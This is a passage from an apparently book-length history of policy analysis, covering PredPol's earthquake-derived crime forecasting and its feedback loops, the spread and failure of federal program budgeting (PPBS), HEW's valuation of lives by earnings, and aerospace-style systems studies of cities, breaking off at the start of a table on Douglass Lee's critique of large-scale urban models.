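If random patrols prevent little crime, a department can try sending officers where the next crime is likely. PredPol, a company founded in 2012, sold software for this. For each shift, the software marked 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map where officers should spend time when they weren't answering calls.

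The method came from the study of earthquakes. A large earthquake raises the chance of more nearby, and seismologists describe this with a formula in which every shock temporarily increases the expected number of further shocks. Burglary has a similar pattern, because burglars often return to the same house or try the one next door. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2011), in *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime*, fitted such a model to burglaries in the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles. A simplified version that the group later used in the field gives the expected rate of crime in a box at time *t* as

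λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω*e*<sup>−ω(*t* − *t*<sub>i</sub>)</sup>.

Here μ is the box's usual rate, and the sum adds a term for each past crime, at time *t*<sub>i</sub>. θ is the average number of further crimes that a crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. Suppose a box usually has 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. The day after a burglary, the expected rate is about 0.038, nearly double the usual rate. A month later, it is back to about 0.021.

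Critics often describe PredPol as battlefield technology, and they are partly right. The Army Research Office helped fund the group's research, alongside civilian sources such as the National Science Foundation. Some of the same researchers also applied the same kind of model to the war in Iraq, in *Self-Exciting Point Process Models of Civilian Deaths in Iraq* (Lewis, Mohler and colleagues, 2012). But the burglary paper appeared first, and it used Los Angeles police data and a formula from seismology, so this history doesn't show that PredPol inherited an objective from the Army.

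The more important transfer was from earthquake forecasting to crime forecasting. Seismometers record a strong earthquake wherever it happens, and a forecast doesn't change what they record. But police records depend partly on where officers go, so using the forecast to decide where to send them can change which crimes are recorded.

### How a record can confirm itself

An invented city shows how this creates a feedback loop. Its two districts, East and West, have the same amount of drug dealing. Because officers patrolled East more in the past, the police record starts with 60 offenses in East and 40 in West. The city has ten patrols, and each finds one offense a week in whichever district it patrols.

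1. The software compares the records and ranks East first.
2. The city sends all ten patrols to East.
3. They find ten offenses there. Nobody finds any in West, because nobody is looking.
4. The record now shows 70 offenses in East and 40 in West, so the software ranks East first again, by a wider margin.

The last column of the table adds five offenses a week that residents of each district report themselves.

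| Week | Recorded in East | Recorded in West | East's share | East's share with residents' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 100 | 40 | 71% | 67% |
| 10 | 160 | 40 | 80% | 70% |
| 20 | 260 | 40 | 87% | 72% |

The correct share is 50 percent throughout. Residents' reports slow the drift but don't stop it, because the patrols keep adding their own finds in East.

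Dividing the patrols in proportion to the record is less extreme, but it doesn't correct the error. East would get six patrols and West four. The patrols would find six offenses in East and four in West, so East's share of the record would stay at 60 percent.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyzed this problem mathematically. They compared the record to an urn of colored balls, one color for each district. The department draws a ball to decide where to patrol, and if the officers find a crime, it adds another ball of that color. If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, the urn eventually fills with its color, and nearly all patrols go to that district. This can happen even if the record was unbiased at the start.

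They also found a remedy, which is to give a discovered crime less weight the more likely the department was to patrol that district. In the proportional version of the example, six crimes found by six patrols and four found by four patrols both come to one crime per patrol, so the districts look equal. The remedy works only if some patrols still go to West.

The loop is weaker for burglary, because victims report it whether or not an officer is nearby. It can also reverse if patrols deter burglars, because recorded burglaries in the patrolled district then fall and the software sends officers elsewhere.

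### Los Angeles, Oakland and Plainfield

The best evidence for PredPol's method comes from a field trial by people who helped create it, several of whom had a financial interest in the company. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared the algorithm with crime analysts in three Los Angeles police divisions. On randomly chosen days, officers got maps from one or the other. In Los Angeles and in a separate comparison in Kent, England, the areas marked by the algorithm contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as those marked by analysts. The researchers also estimated that patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect.

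The comparison of forecasts is fairly convincing because the map officers received was chosen at random. The 7.4 percent figure is less certain because it depends on how crime varied with the time officers spent in the boxes, which was not randomly assigned.

A second paper from the trial, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when police used the algorithm's forecasts and days when they used the analysts'. This suggests the algorithm was no worse than the analysts on this measure, but it can't show that either was fair, since both worked from police records.

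Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, ran the published version of the algorithm on more doubtful data, the Oakland police's records of drug crimes, and compared the results with estimates of drug use based on a national survey. Estimated drug use was spread across much of the city, but the algorithm concentrated on a few neighborhoods that the police already visited often. Police following it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the estimated rates of drug use were similar. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find 20 percent more crime in the chosen places, the algorithm's crime forecasts for those places rose steadily.

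This was a simulation, and no Oakland officers used its forecasts on patrol. PredPol also said it did not forecast drug crimes, for much the same reason Lum and Isaac gave. Their result is a good argument against using the method for crimes that police mostly discover themselves, but a weaker one against using it for burglary.

PredPol's software did poorly at predicting crimes in Plainfield, New Jersey. Sankin and Mattu (2023), in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*, checked 23,631 predictions from 2018 against crimes reported to the police. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below half a percent. A Plainfield police captain said the department had hardly used the software, which weakens the usual defense that patrols had prevented the predicted crimes.

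The software may have been better than guessing despite its low rate, because burglary in any one box during any one shift is rare. In a hypothetical town with 700 boxes, three shifts a day and two burglaries a day, a random guess would be right about 0.1 percent of the time. A forecast that was right 0.4 percent of the time would be right four times as often, but an officer who followed it would still find nothing on 249 visits out of 250. A forecast can therefore seem useless to a police department even if it beat an analyst in a trial.

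### Police forecasting in 2025 and 2026

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing the cost, and Santa Cruz, one of the company's first customers, banned predictive policing two months later. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and sells its own software for directing patrols. Other police departments have bought software that joins their databases.

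Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts about places, such as PredPol's. In August 2025 the British government announced a plan for a crime map of England and Wales that would use AI to predict where crime will happen, with prototypes due by April 2026 and a working system by 2030. The map would combine data from the police, local councils and social services. Whether that weakens the feedback loop will depend on how much of the data comes from places where officials were already looking.

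## Program budgeting outside the Pentagon

The fire and police analysts worked on one service at a time. In August 1965, President Johnson extended the Pentagon's Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) to the rest of the federal government, where one system had to suit everything from the farm programs to the State Department. In 1971, the White House budget office stopped requiring it. Much of the argument over why PPBS failed is about fit, meaning whether an organization has the people, information and authority a tool needs to work.

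### From an objective to a budget

An ordinary government budget lists what each office will spend next year on things like salaries, travel and equipment. PPBS starts from the purpose of the spending:

1. Officials state an objective, such as fewer children with measles.
2. They group everything that serves the objective into one program, even if several offices run the parts.
3. Analysts look for other ways to reach the objective and compare their costs and effects.
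4. They estimate what each option will cost over several years.
5. The head of the agency chooses, and the first year of the chosen plan becomes the budget request.

Counting costs over several years can change which option is the better choice, for example when a health department can vaccinate the same number of children with vans or in new clinics.

| Option | Year 1 | Year 2 | Years 3 to 5, each | Five-year total |
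|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vans | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million | $15 million |
| Clinics | $1 million | $4 million | $5 million | $20 million |

A one-year budget makes the clinics look $2 million cheaper, but they cost $5 million more in the end. This mistake was a serious risk in budgeting for weapons, because first-year spending on a new bomber is a small part of what it costs to build and fly.

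Grouping by purpose also let McNamara's staff directly compare weapons from different services. The Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles and the Navy's missile submarines were all meant to deter a nuclear attack, so the Pentagon put them in one program. Civilian activities are often harder to sort. School lunches feed children, but they also use up surplus crops and so support farm prices. If an agency puts the lunches under nutrition, they may look like an expensive way to feed children, because the budget doesn't show the benefit to farmers.

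### Johnson's order

Johnson announced the system in *Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads* (1965). He promised that it would let the government identify its goals precisely, choose the most urgent ones, find the cheapest effective way to reach them, look beyond next year's costs and measure results. He compared the change to trading old cannon for new missiles, but he also told the agency heads that no system could make their decisions for them.

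Each agency was to have a central analysis staff reporting directly to its head. In *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field*, political scientist Beryl Radin traces this arrangement to the Defense Department, where reformers assumed that analysts belonged at the top of the organization and would serve its senior executives.

The schedule was tight. In a memorandum of the same day, the White House (1965) told agencies to start planning at once, although detailed instructions were still weeks away. *PPBS comes to Washington* (Held, 1966) reports that by May 1966, about nine months later, all departments and most agencies were using PPBS for their preliminary spending plans. McNamara had also moved fast, but he could draw on more than a decade of RAND's work on the same problems.

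Some agencies moved faster than Johnson expected, but in November 1966, fifteen months after he had called the system's aims simple, he complained that too many had been slow to set it up, that those that had it often didn't use it for important decisions, and that much of the analysis was not good enough (Johnson, 1966, *Memorandum on the Operation of the Government-Wide Planning, Programing, and Budgeting Systems*). He told agency heads that nobody would question objectives or present alternatives unless the heads themselves insisted on it.

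### Wildavsky's argument

The best-known case against the transfer is Aaron Wildavsky's *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969). Wildavsky, a political scientist who studied budgeting, wanted the government to do more analysis and thought PPBS was getting in the way. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. PPBS had some limited success in the Defense Department because a small group of talented analysts already existed when McNamara arrived.
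2. These analysts had spent years on strategy and supply, so they shared a vocabulary, some methods and the beginnings of a theory.
3. McNamara understood their studies and was determined to use them.
4. The armed forces already accepted planning. The reformers mainly had to make the planners think about cost.
5. A president has more control over defense than over most domestic programs, where congressional committees, states and organized beneficiaries have a say.
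6. Most domestic agencies had few of these advantages.
7. Ordering all of them to adopt PPBS would therefore produce a great deal of paper in the right format and little good analysis. It would also use up the time of the few people who could have done better work on a smaller number of problems.

The shortage of analysts was the easiest of these obstacles to overcome, because analysts could move to civilian agencies. William Gorham, who had worked at RAND and the Pentagon, took charge of analysis at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), and within about a year his staff had produced a serious study of disease control. RAND's Joseph Kershaw did similar work at the new antipoverty agency. However, neither man could transfer to his new agency the kind of authority that the Secretary of Defense had over the Pentagon.

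Years of prior work made officials more likely to use an analysis but did not guarantee that the analysis was right. RAND's 1950 bomber study, for example, came from experienced military analysts and still had a poor objective.

Wildavsky's point about control gets some support from Henry Rowen, RAND's president and a defender of PPBS, which he had helped introduce at the Budget Bureau. In *Assessing the Role of Systematic Decision Making in the Public Sector*, Rowen (1970) accepts the account of ordinary government given by Wildavsky and the political scientist Charles Lindblom, in which officials make small changes, bargain with one another and seek agreement more than the best policy. Rowen also agrees that analysis can hardly change some programs, such as crop supports and welfare payments, because they exist to transfer income, their recipients have come to treat the money almost as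 a right, and Congress guards the bargains behind them. Even there, he says, cost-benefit studies seemed to have ended some of the worst programs.

Rowen also identifies an obstacle that had little to do with staff quality. The Pentagon bought and ran its own forces, but many domestic agencies sent money to local governments, which ran the programs and had the data. Local officials had reason to withhold the data because others might hold them responsible for the results. Federal officials often didn't ask for it because nobody held them responsible. Rowen mentions bureaucrats who avoid collecting data even for their own use so that no one can demand it.

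Rowen and Wildavsky disagree mainly about what to do with poorly understood programs. The relationship between an activity's inputs and outputs, which economists call its production function, is fairly well known for collecting taxes or launching satellites, but poorly known for teaching children to read. When people don't know what works, Rowen observes, they judge a program by its inputs, such as hospital beds per resident. He cites an argument, abandoned by the time he wrote, that the budget for basic science should grow by 15 percent a year. He expects analysis to help most in such areas, provided that somebody could in principle find out what works. Agencies with well-understood jobs probably do them reasonably well already, or do them badly for political reasons that a study won't fix. His example of political failure is the Post Office, where a presidential commission was about to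 report that roughly a fifth of a $7 billion budget was wasted.

If Rowen is right, the domestic agencies needed analysis more than the Pentagon did, and Wildavsky's list shows only that the analysis would be difficult. But PPBS called for a complete set of programs and costs from each agency every year. An agency that doesn't know how to teach reading needs experiments that may take years, and it has a reason to write down a guess when the budget is due. The economist Werner Hirsch, commenting on Rowen's paper, agreed that program budgeting could help where an output could be defined but nobody had yet estimated it. He warned that uncertainty about how to produce the output also mattered.

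### What happened in the agencies

Evidence from the agencies mostly supports Wildavsky's prediction. In 1969 Edwin Harper, Fred Kramer and Andrew Rouse published *Implementation and Use of PPB in Sixteen Federal Agencies*, based on a study by the Budget Bureau. They found that most of the agencies planned and budgeted much as they had before. An agency did better when its head wanted analysis and used it. That fits what Wildavsky wrote about McNamara, but it also means that a domestic agency could make some use of the system under that kind of leader. The Budget Bureau had been running the reform itself, so its unfavorable findings are easier to believe.

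In June 1971 the Office of Management and Budget, the Budget Bureau's successor, told agencies that they no longer had to submit the multi-year plans, program memoranda and special studies that PPBS required. In *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973), Allen Schick, another scholar of budgeting, attributes the end of PPBS partly to its hurried introduction everywhere at once, weak leadership, too few analysts, poor data, and reformers who had little respect for how budget offices worked. But he thinks the decisive cause was that PPBS never entered the routines by which agencies prepared and justified their budgets. Congress kept voting money by the old accounts and budget officers kept preparing those accounts, while the analysts wrote their papers separately.

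Schick and Wildavsky agree on most of the facts but draw nearly opposite lessons. Wildavsky wanted to separate analysis from the budget so that analysts could choose problems where they had something to offer. Schick thought this separation had made the analysts powerless. The Pentagon's experience under McNamara favors Schick, because the services had to argue in program budgeting's terms to get their money. But it doesn't show that a cabinet secretary with less control over spending could have made anyone do the same.

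### Counting deaths and counting earnings

HEW's disease-control analysis of 1966 is one of the best examples of what PPBS could produce. Gorham's staff compared programs against several diseases and, in related work, road injuries. For each they estimated the cost from 1968 to 1972, the deaths it would prevent, and the savings in medical bills and lost earnings. Some of the results, rounded, were:

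| Program | Cost per death averted | Savings per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading people to wear seat belts | $87 | $1,351 |
| Motorcycle helmets | about $3,000 | $56 |
| Cervical cancer | about $3,500 | $9 |
| Reducing drunk driving | about $5,300 | $21.50 |
| Tuberculosis | about $23,000 | $4.40 |
| Colorectal cancer | about $43,000 | $0.50 |

Seat belts rank first and colorectal cancer last on both deaths prevented and money saved per dollar spent, but cervical cancer ranks above drunk driving on deaths and below it on savings. If each program could grow at its existing cost per death prevented, another $1 million spent on cervical cancer would prevent about 285 deaths and save $9 million in bills and earnings. The same amount spent on drunk driving would prevent about 190 deaths and save $21.5 million. If the department chose between the two by savings, it would prevent about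 95 fewer deaths.

Multiplying the two columns gives the savings for each death averted. They come to a little over $30,000 for cervical cancer and about $114,000 for drunk driving. Part of the difference is that preventing crashes also prevents injuries that don't kill anyone. Much of the rest comes from how the method values a life, which is by the earnings that a death would cut off:

*V* = Σ *E*<sub>t</sub>/(1 + *r*)<sup>t</sup>.

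Here *E*<sub>t</sub> is what the person would have earned *t* years from now, and *r* is the discount rate, which makes later earnings count for less. With a rate of 4 percent, retirement at 65 and steady pay, the formula gives the following values for four invented people.

| Person | Years of paid work ahead | Value of future earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 25 earning $6,000 a year | 40 | $119,000 |
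| Child of 5 who will earn $6,000 a year from age 20 | 45 | $69,000 |
| Woman of 55 earning $3,000 a year | 10 | $24,000 |
| Retired person of 70 | 0 | $0 |

Because the method values lives by earnings, it gives less value to the lives of old people, people too ill or disabled to work, and women and Black workers, whom employers paid less. A child counts for less than a young adult because the child's earnings are further in the future. Housewives would have counted for nothing, so analysts usually assigned a value to their work, and federal estimates of the time used the wages of domestic servants. The method therefore tends to give less value to preventing a death from cervical cancer, which kills only women, many of them past the middle of their working lives, than to preventing a death in a crash, where many of the victims are young men.

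Counting deaths has its own bias, because it treats a death at 80 and a death at 8 as the same loss. Someone who cares about years of life might reasonably rank the road programs higher than the first column does. But that argument doesn't justify the earnings measure, which would still count a well-paid man for more than a badly paid woman of the same age.

The seat belt figure has a different weakness. HEW assumed that a publicity campaign costing about $2 million would persuade enough people to buckle up to prevent almost 23,000 deaths. Leon Robertson and colleagues later tested such publicity on a cable television system that could send different advertisements to different homes. In 1974 they reported that they had found no effect on seat belt use after nine months. HEW's most impressive number was therefore probably wrong by either measure, because HEW had misjudged how drivers would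 respond.

### Where the earnings measure came from

Valuing people by their earnings began outside defense work. William Petty estimated the money value of England's people from their labor in the seventeenth century, and in 1930 Louis Dublin and Alfred Lotka, statisticians at a life insurance company, published *The Money Value of a Man*. The measure makes sense for an insurer because a family that loses a breadwinner loses that person's income. HEW's analysts took it from health economics, where it was already common.

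It also remained in use after PPBS ended. Graham and Vaupel (1981) looked at 35 studies of the costs and benefits of health, safety and environmental programs. Of the 24 that put a dollar value on lives, 15 used lost earnings. The other 11 estimated the cost per life saved and left readers to decide how much a life was worth.

The economic objection to the measure is that it equates national income with welfare. *The Road to Cost Effectiveness Analysis*, a later survey of the field, points out that people may prefer more leisure or cleaner air to more goods, so even a market economy doesn't aim for the highest possible income. The survey therefore lists avoiding pain and grief as a benefit of better health, along with lower medical spending and averted losses of earnings. Grief is harder to value than lost earnings because it has no published price, whereas analysts can look up wages.

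Economists developed an alternative measure based on how much people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. If each of 10,000 people would pay $20 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, they would together pay $200,000 to prevent one expected death. Retired people have a value under this measure, though rich people can still pay more than poor ones. Thomas Schelling, an economist who had spent time at RAND and is best known for his work on nuclear strategy, made an early and influential argument for it in 1968. In this case, someone from defense analysis helped correct a measure that civilians had long used.

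HEW did adopt the Pentagon's practice of ranking very different programs in one table. But Gorham told Congress in 1967 that the department had not tried to work out whether another million dollars would do more good in health, education or welfare, and that he no longer thought such an analysis possible. Johnson had promised that PPBS would help the government choose among its goals. At HEW, which probably had the best civilian analysts, it helped to choose among ways of preventing deaths, a more modest but still valuable use.

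### Whether anyone gave PPBS a fair trial

Defenders of PPBS could say that the government rushed it into agencies without enough trained people and gave up after six years. Johnson's memorandum supports them on the rush. But this defense could be used to excuse almost any failure. Governments may be unable to carry out a reform that needs skilled staff, good data, a committed leader and a decade of preparation in every agency at once.

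Harlow (1973) argues in *On the Decline and Possible Fall of PPBS* that the system's proponents had a naive idea of politics and that the system as a whole failed for exactly the reasons early critics had predicted. But he also thinks that its productive parts never needed the overall framework. HEW's study supports this, since an analyst could have compared cancer screening with motorcycle helmets without sorting the whole department into programs.

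A fair test would have started with a few agencies that had good analysts and data, left similar agencies alone for several years, and then compared the two groups' decisions. Johnson's order made this impossible by including all the agencies at once. Nobody can know how a slower introduction would have turned out, but the uneven results in the 1969 survey suggest that a handful of agencies would have kept the system and found it useful.

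The analysis offices are the defenders' best evidence. HEW's became the planning and evaluation office of today's health department and kept producing studies for decades after the budget office stopped asking for program memoranda. Gorham left in 1968 to run the new Urban Institute, which studied social programs from outside the government. The offices survived without PPBS, which suggests that analysis can last but weakens the claim that it had to be part of a budgeting system.

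Rowen judged success differently. He wanted agencies, legislators, mayors and lobbyists to bring their own numbers, so that people who disagreed could attack each other's assumptions in detail. He thought much of the analysis would be partisan, and he did not expect it to produce one correct and consistent set of choices. People like the New Yorkers who went to court over their firehouses would benefit from this approach only if someone paid for their analysts.

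Analysis also gives power to whoever controls it. Rowen reports a memorandum that Schelling wrote for a Senate committee in January 1968 about extending PPBS in foreign affairs. Schelling expected the extension mainly to give the Secretary of State more authority over other departments, and only secondarily to improve budgets. Officials who resisted PPBS may have understood this.

### Criticism inside the Pentagon

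Within a couple of years of Johnson's order, Senator Henry Jackson led congressional hearings on PPBS. According to Acquisition Talk's *The issue of centralized control in defense budgeting* (2019), the hearings made the career of RAND's James Schlesinger, who became Secretary of Defense in 1973. Schlesinger told the senators that analysis could sharpen a decision-maker's intuition but could not replace it. Rowen found that some members of Congress thought PPBS an "oversold, primitive, misused technique", while others wanted Congress itself to use it.

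The Defense Department kept the system but changed who controlled it. Melvin Laird, who became secretary in 1969, let the military services propose their own programs within spending limits, and the civilian analysts who had dominated under McNamara mostly reviewed what the services sent them. The department later added "execution" to the name, making it PPBE, because critics complained that officials paid too little attention to what happened after they approved the money.

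In 2024 a commission set up by Congress to study PPBE recommended replacing it. The commission found the process too slow and rigid now that useful technology often comes from private companies and changes quickly. Planners start on a budget about two years before anyone can spend the money. That delay is tolerable for a submarine that takes a decade to design and build, but software may be out of date by the time the money for it arrives.

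## Defining the problem: cities studied with the methods of weapons planning

Program budgeting begins when officials state an objective. By then, somebody has usually decided what the system under study includes, what threatens it and who the client is. These choices define the problem, but they are easy to overlook because they rarely appear in the calculation. Analysts look for options only inside the system, rank them by how well they deal with the threat, and answer to the client.

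Air defense planners in the 1950s had little trouble defining their problem. Their system consisted of radars, interceptors and bases, the threat was Soviet bombers, and the client could give orders to nearly everyone involved. Defining the problem is harder for a city that wants to do something about slums. Suppose a district has 300 dilapidated apartments, each with one family. The city tears them down, and developers put up sound apartments that the old tenants cannot afford. As a result, 240 of the families end up in dilapidated apartments elsewhere in the city.

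| What the city counts as the problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dilapidated apartments in the district | 300 | 0 |
| Families from the district who live in dilapidated apartments | 300 | 240 |

The program is a complete success by the first definition, but by the second it improved the housing of 60 families and forced all 300 to move.

A bad proxy is a different fault. If the inspectors had looked only at peeling paint and missed the broken boilers, the city could have fixed that by sending better inspectors. But in this example they counted every apartment correctly. A rough way to tell the two faults apart is to ask whether the plan would still disappoint the people it was meant to help if the measurements were perfect. If it would, better data won't fix it. New York's fire analysts also worked within a definition of this kind, since they mostly took the fires as given and asked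 how to respond to them.

### Blight as the enemy

The historian Jennifer Light argues in *From Warfare to Welfare* (2003) that American city leaders and the federal government chose to attack urban problems with techniques first designed against foreign enemies. The new threats were chaos, social unrest and blight (the planners' word for the spreading decay of a neighborhood).

A review in Society and Space that draws on Light's book describes how companies such as Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas set up divisions for civil or urban systems and looked for problems to fit the solutions they already had. At RAND, Guy Pauker and others turned from counterinsurgency in Vietnam to riots in American cities. According to the review, defense and urban professionals both worked to redefine urban problems as "like" military ones because this made the tools easier to transfer.

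Someone who studies a riot as an insurgency has decided, before collecting any data, to look for organizers, supporters and contested territory. But *Into the Wild Blue Yonder* (von Hoffman, 2011), a history of the period's housing policy, notes that the riots of the 1960s often began when police arrested a local resident. If so, police conduct may be part of the problem, and a study done for the police department is unlikely to define it that way.

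Los Angeles experimented with using infrared aerial surveillance instead of ground surveys to assess housing conditions. An aerial picture quickly covers a whole district and shows roofs, yards and empty lots, but it doesn't show whether the toilet works, how many people share a room or what they pay for it. Part of the problem is that the pictures are an imperfect proxy for housing conditions, which the city could check by inspecting a sample of the houses. But even if the pictures identified every bad building, they would describe housing as a condition of the land, and nobody would have asked the tenants what they needed.

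Defense analysts in the 1960s adopted this way of seeing a slum from their clients, who had used it for decades. Light's later research, which Dizikes also describes, found that planners in the 1930s had already borrowed ideas from ecology and natural resource planning. They came to think of cities as a resource that could be renewed, and this helped to justify clearing whole areas, often dense working-class neighborhoods.

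City officials also invited them in. At a 1963 conference sponsored by NASA and the Ford Foundation, participants discussed a challenge from Oakland's city manager, who wanted defense and aerospace engineers to work on urban problems. In May 1965, von Hoffman reports, the presidents of three national organizations of local governments asked Vice President Hubert Humphrey for one or more national research centers. The centers were to determine, among other things, "the nature of the good city", which left even the definition of the problem to the researchers.

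Humphrey passed the idea to Robert Weaver, who ran the federal housing agency. Weaver liked it but warned that methods such as operations research worked in "closed systems" like weapons production and might not work in a city. Residents, unlike missile parts, decide for themselves where to live and which services to use, and these decisions "can play havoc with any assumptions built into the analysis". Weaver added that cities have many political decision-makers with different values, and that the systems studies his own agency had funded neglected social and aesthetic questions. He still expected science to help, and his agency was already working with the Defense Department and the aerospace industry on proposals for housing and urban design.

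### California buys a study of crime

Aerospace companies needed new customers after the Pentagon cut its orders in 1963 and 1964, particularly for large missile systems. The Defense Department's share of their sales fell from 77 percent in 1961 to 54 percent in 1966. *Diversification Into Civilian Public Sector Markets* (Weidenbaum, 1969) recounts that the companies had already tried selling the public products as varied as canoes and coffins, and that most of these attempts lost money. NASA made up much of the decline in defense sales, and its contracts led the companies to think they could sell their skill in managing large systems to other agencies.

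But many civilian agencies had never bought anything of the kind. Weidenbaum explains that contractors often had to create the market first, by persuading officials that the government should pay for such work at all. This gave the seller a part in defining the problem, and a company that sells large technical systems has a reason to conclude that the customer needs one. The industry thought it was succeeding. In *The 1966 Aerospace Year Book* (1966), the Aerospace Industries Association announced that national and state governments had come to realize what the industry could do beyond aviation and space, and gave transportation and pollution as examples.

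California was its best-known civilian customer. The state added a nine-month study of welfare, due in March 1967, to its first four studies. The sociologist Ida Hoos followed the work with some funding from NASA and presented her observations in *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems* (1967) at a meeting of the American Astronautical Society.

The contract for the crime study, which went to Space-General, left much undefined. Hoos observes that hiring a company to train a few thousand people in a given period is very different from asking an industry how to cope with crime in six months. The problem could be defined as the small share of offenses that the police solve, the harm to victims, or the conditions that lead people to offend. Each definition involves different agencies and makes different remedies look good.

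A hypothetical state has 100,000 burglaries a year, and its police solve 20,000 of them. The state can choose between two programs. With surveillance cameras, the police would solve 30,000 burglaries, but none would be prevented. Better locks would prevent 10,000 burglaries, and the police would still solve one in five of the rest.

| Program | Burglaries | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
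| Neither | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20% |
| Cameras | 100,000 | 30,000 | 30% |
| Locks | 90,000 | 18,000 | 20% |

If the state defines the problem as the small share of burglaries that the police solve, the locks achieve nothing by that measure, although 10,000 fewer homes are burgled. The cameras look excellent because everyone's loss of privacy isn't counted. An engineer on the California study saw this danger and told Hoos's readers, in effect, that people would have to put a price on their values and fight to have them included in the system, or it would leave them out. Hoos adds that if detecting crime is the main objective, we may all find electrodes in our vitamin pills.

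The other subjects widened in the same way. A transportation study that began with miles of freeway and airport locations led to the question of how much recreation land Californians would give up for roads. Besides disposal, the waste study turned out to involve the limits of local jurisdictions and the standards people wanted for their surroundings.

Revising a problem as one learns about it was part of military systems analysis. Hoos cites a 1960 paper in which Hitch wrote that RAND had never been able to define satisfactory objectives at the start of a major systems study. RAND's air defense group of 1948 had done something similar when it declined to recommend a system until someone had considered American strategy as a whole. California copied the aerospace industry's way of doing business more faithfully than RAND's way of doing analysis. Its contracts resembled orders for equipment,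 which made it difficult to revise the problem during a study. A customer can test a rocket against its specifications, but a company fulfilled its contract for a social study by delivering a report on time. When officials described the job in detail, bidders tended to repeat the description, and when officials described it generally, the proposals were vague.

### What Hoos could show

Hoos found that the studies varied widely in quality. Sanitary engineers could deal confidently with parts of the waste problem, and highway engineers had some relevant experience of transportation. For other problems, the companies assembled teams whose "demography specialist" might have learned the subject as an undergraduate minor. Hoos remarks that no aerospace company would let ornithologists design a bomber just because some of them had taken courses in aerodynamics. The teams hired outside experts as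 consultants, but the final reports seldom reflected their advice. Many of the recommendations were common sense and did not come from the analysis.

Hoos says much less about what the companies recommended or what the state adopted. The companies were pleased enough with the studies to cite them in later bids, while officials privately said they were relieved if a study had not hurt them too badly. An official could use a favorable study as support and give an unfavorable one to an internal task force to bury. A study could also provide what she calls a "graceful non-solution" to a politically awkward problem, because an official who had hired experts could not be accused of doing nothing.

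Little seems to have changed in criminal justice after Space-General made its proposals, though the evidence is indirect. Some years later California used a federal grant to create a Joint Council on Technology and the Administration of Justice, and described it as the state's first attempt at a way to evaluate and coordinate the many agencies involved. Evidently the agencies still didn't work as one system.

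Hoos rarely ties her harshest charges to a particular report, either here or in her paper of the following year. She also thought it was too early to draw conclusions about the California experience, and allowed that it might be a case of poor workmanship. If, as she reports, engineers did better on subjects they knew, part of the fault lay in staffing. Her evidence on the contracts is more persuasive than her evidence on the method, because companies would have had the same incentives whatever technique they used.

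### San Francisco's housing model

San Francisco tried a more ambitious approach. Its planning commission hired the consulting firm Arthur D. Little to help with its Community Renewal Program, part of a federal effort to plan urban renewal across whole cities. The firm began by gathering data, and its *Data abstracts, San Francisco community renewal program* (1963) runs to 393 pages.

Robinson, Wolfe and Barringer (1965), in *A Simulation Model for Renewal Programming*, describe the computer model that followed. It simulated the many separate private-market decisions that change who lives in a city's housing and what condition it is in. Planners could then enter a public policy and see how occupancy and the housing stock might change.

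An invented example shows why this was worth attempting. An owner rents out a run-down apartment for $60 a month to a family that can pay at most $75. The city begins to enforce its housing code, which requires $3,000 of repairs. To earn 10 percent on that money, the owner needs another $300 a year, or $25 a month, so the owner raises the rent to $85 and the family leaves. In the next round of the simulation, the family competes for cheaper apartments elsewhere, which may raise rents there and push out somebody else. A map of dilapidated buildings would show that the apartment had improved, but not that the family had moved or any effect on other rents.

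The model had a better problem definition than the campaign against blight because it treated a slum as the result of choices by owners and tenants. That idea is not especially military, and it is close to what Weaver had asked analysts to consider.

The system still had an odd boundary, because the model left out transportation and how easily people could reach their jobs. The summary published with the article suggests that San Francisco's small area may partly explain the omission. But the city is the center of a much larger region, and a family that can't afford to live there may move across the bay and commute. A model that stops at the city limits no longer counts that family, which may make the city's housing look better. The boundary suited the client, since San Francisco's planning commission had no authority over Oakland.

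Garry Brewer, who published much of his work on such models at RAND, wrote a book about the San Francisco model and a similar model for Pittsburgh. He judged them on pragmatic, technical, theoretical and ethical grounds. DeLeon (1973) reviewed the book in *Problems in Urban Modeling* and found its criticisms incisive. Brewer (1970) had earlier examined two unnamed cases in *Evaluation and Innovation in Urban Research*, and found salesmanship, technical and theoretical weaknesses, and participants who saw the work in vastly different ways. Von Hoffman judged the urban renewal models of the period absurdly complex and of little use for policy decisions.

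The division between the people who built models and the people who used them was a lasting problem. Writing about models for decision-making in general, Brewer (1975), in *An Analyst's View of the Uses and Abuses of Modeling for Decisionmaking*, complains that users did not know how the information in a model had been produced, and that the experts had given up responsibility for it. Under those conditions a badly drawn boundary is hard for anyone to notice, because the client doesn't know it is there and the modeler thinks judging its consequences is the client's job.

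### Lee's seven faults

The best-known attack on these models is "Requiem for Large-Scale Models", which the planner Douglass Lee published in 1973. He used "large-scale" for models that try to describe an entire urban area, including its land use, population and economy. In a 1994 definition quoted in *A physiology-inspired framework for holistic city simulations* (2021), he described them as dividing the area into hundreds or even thousands of zones. Lee listed seven faults in these models. The last column of the table is not from his list, but a judgment about where each fault mainly came from.

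| Lee's name for the fault | What goes wrong | Likely main source |
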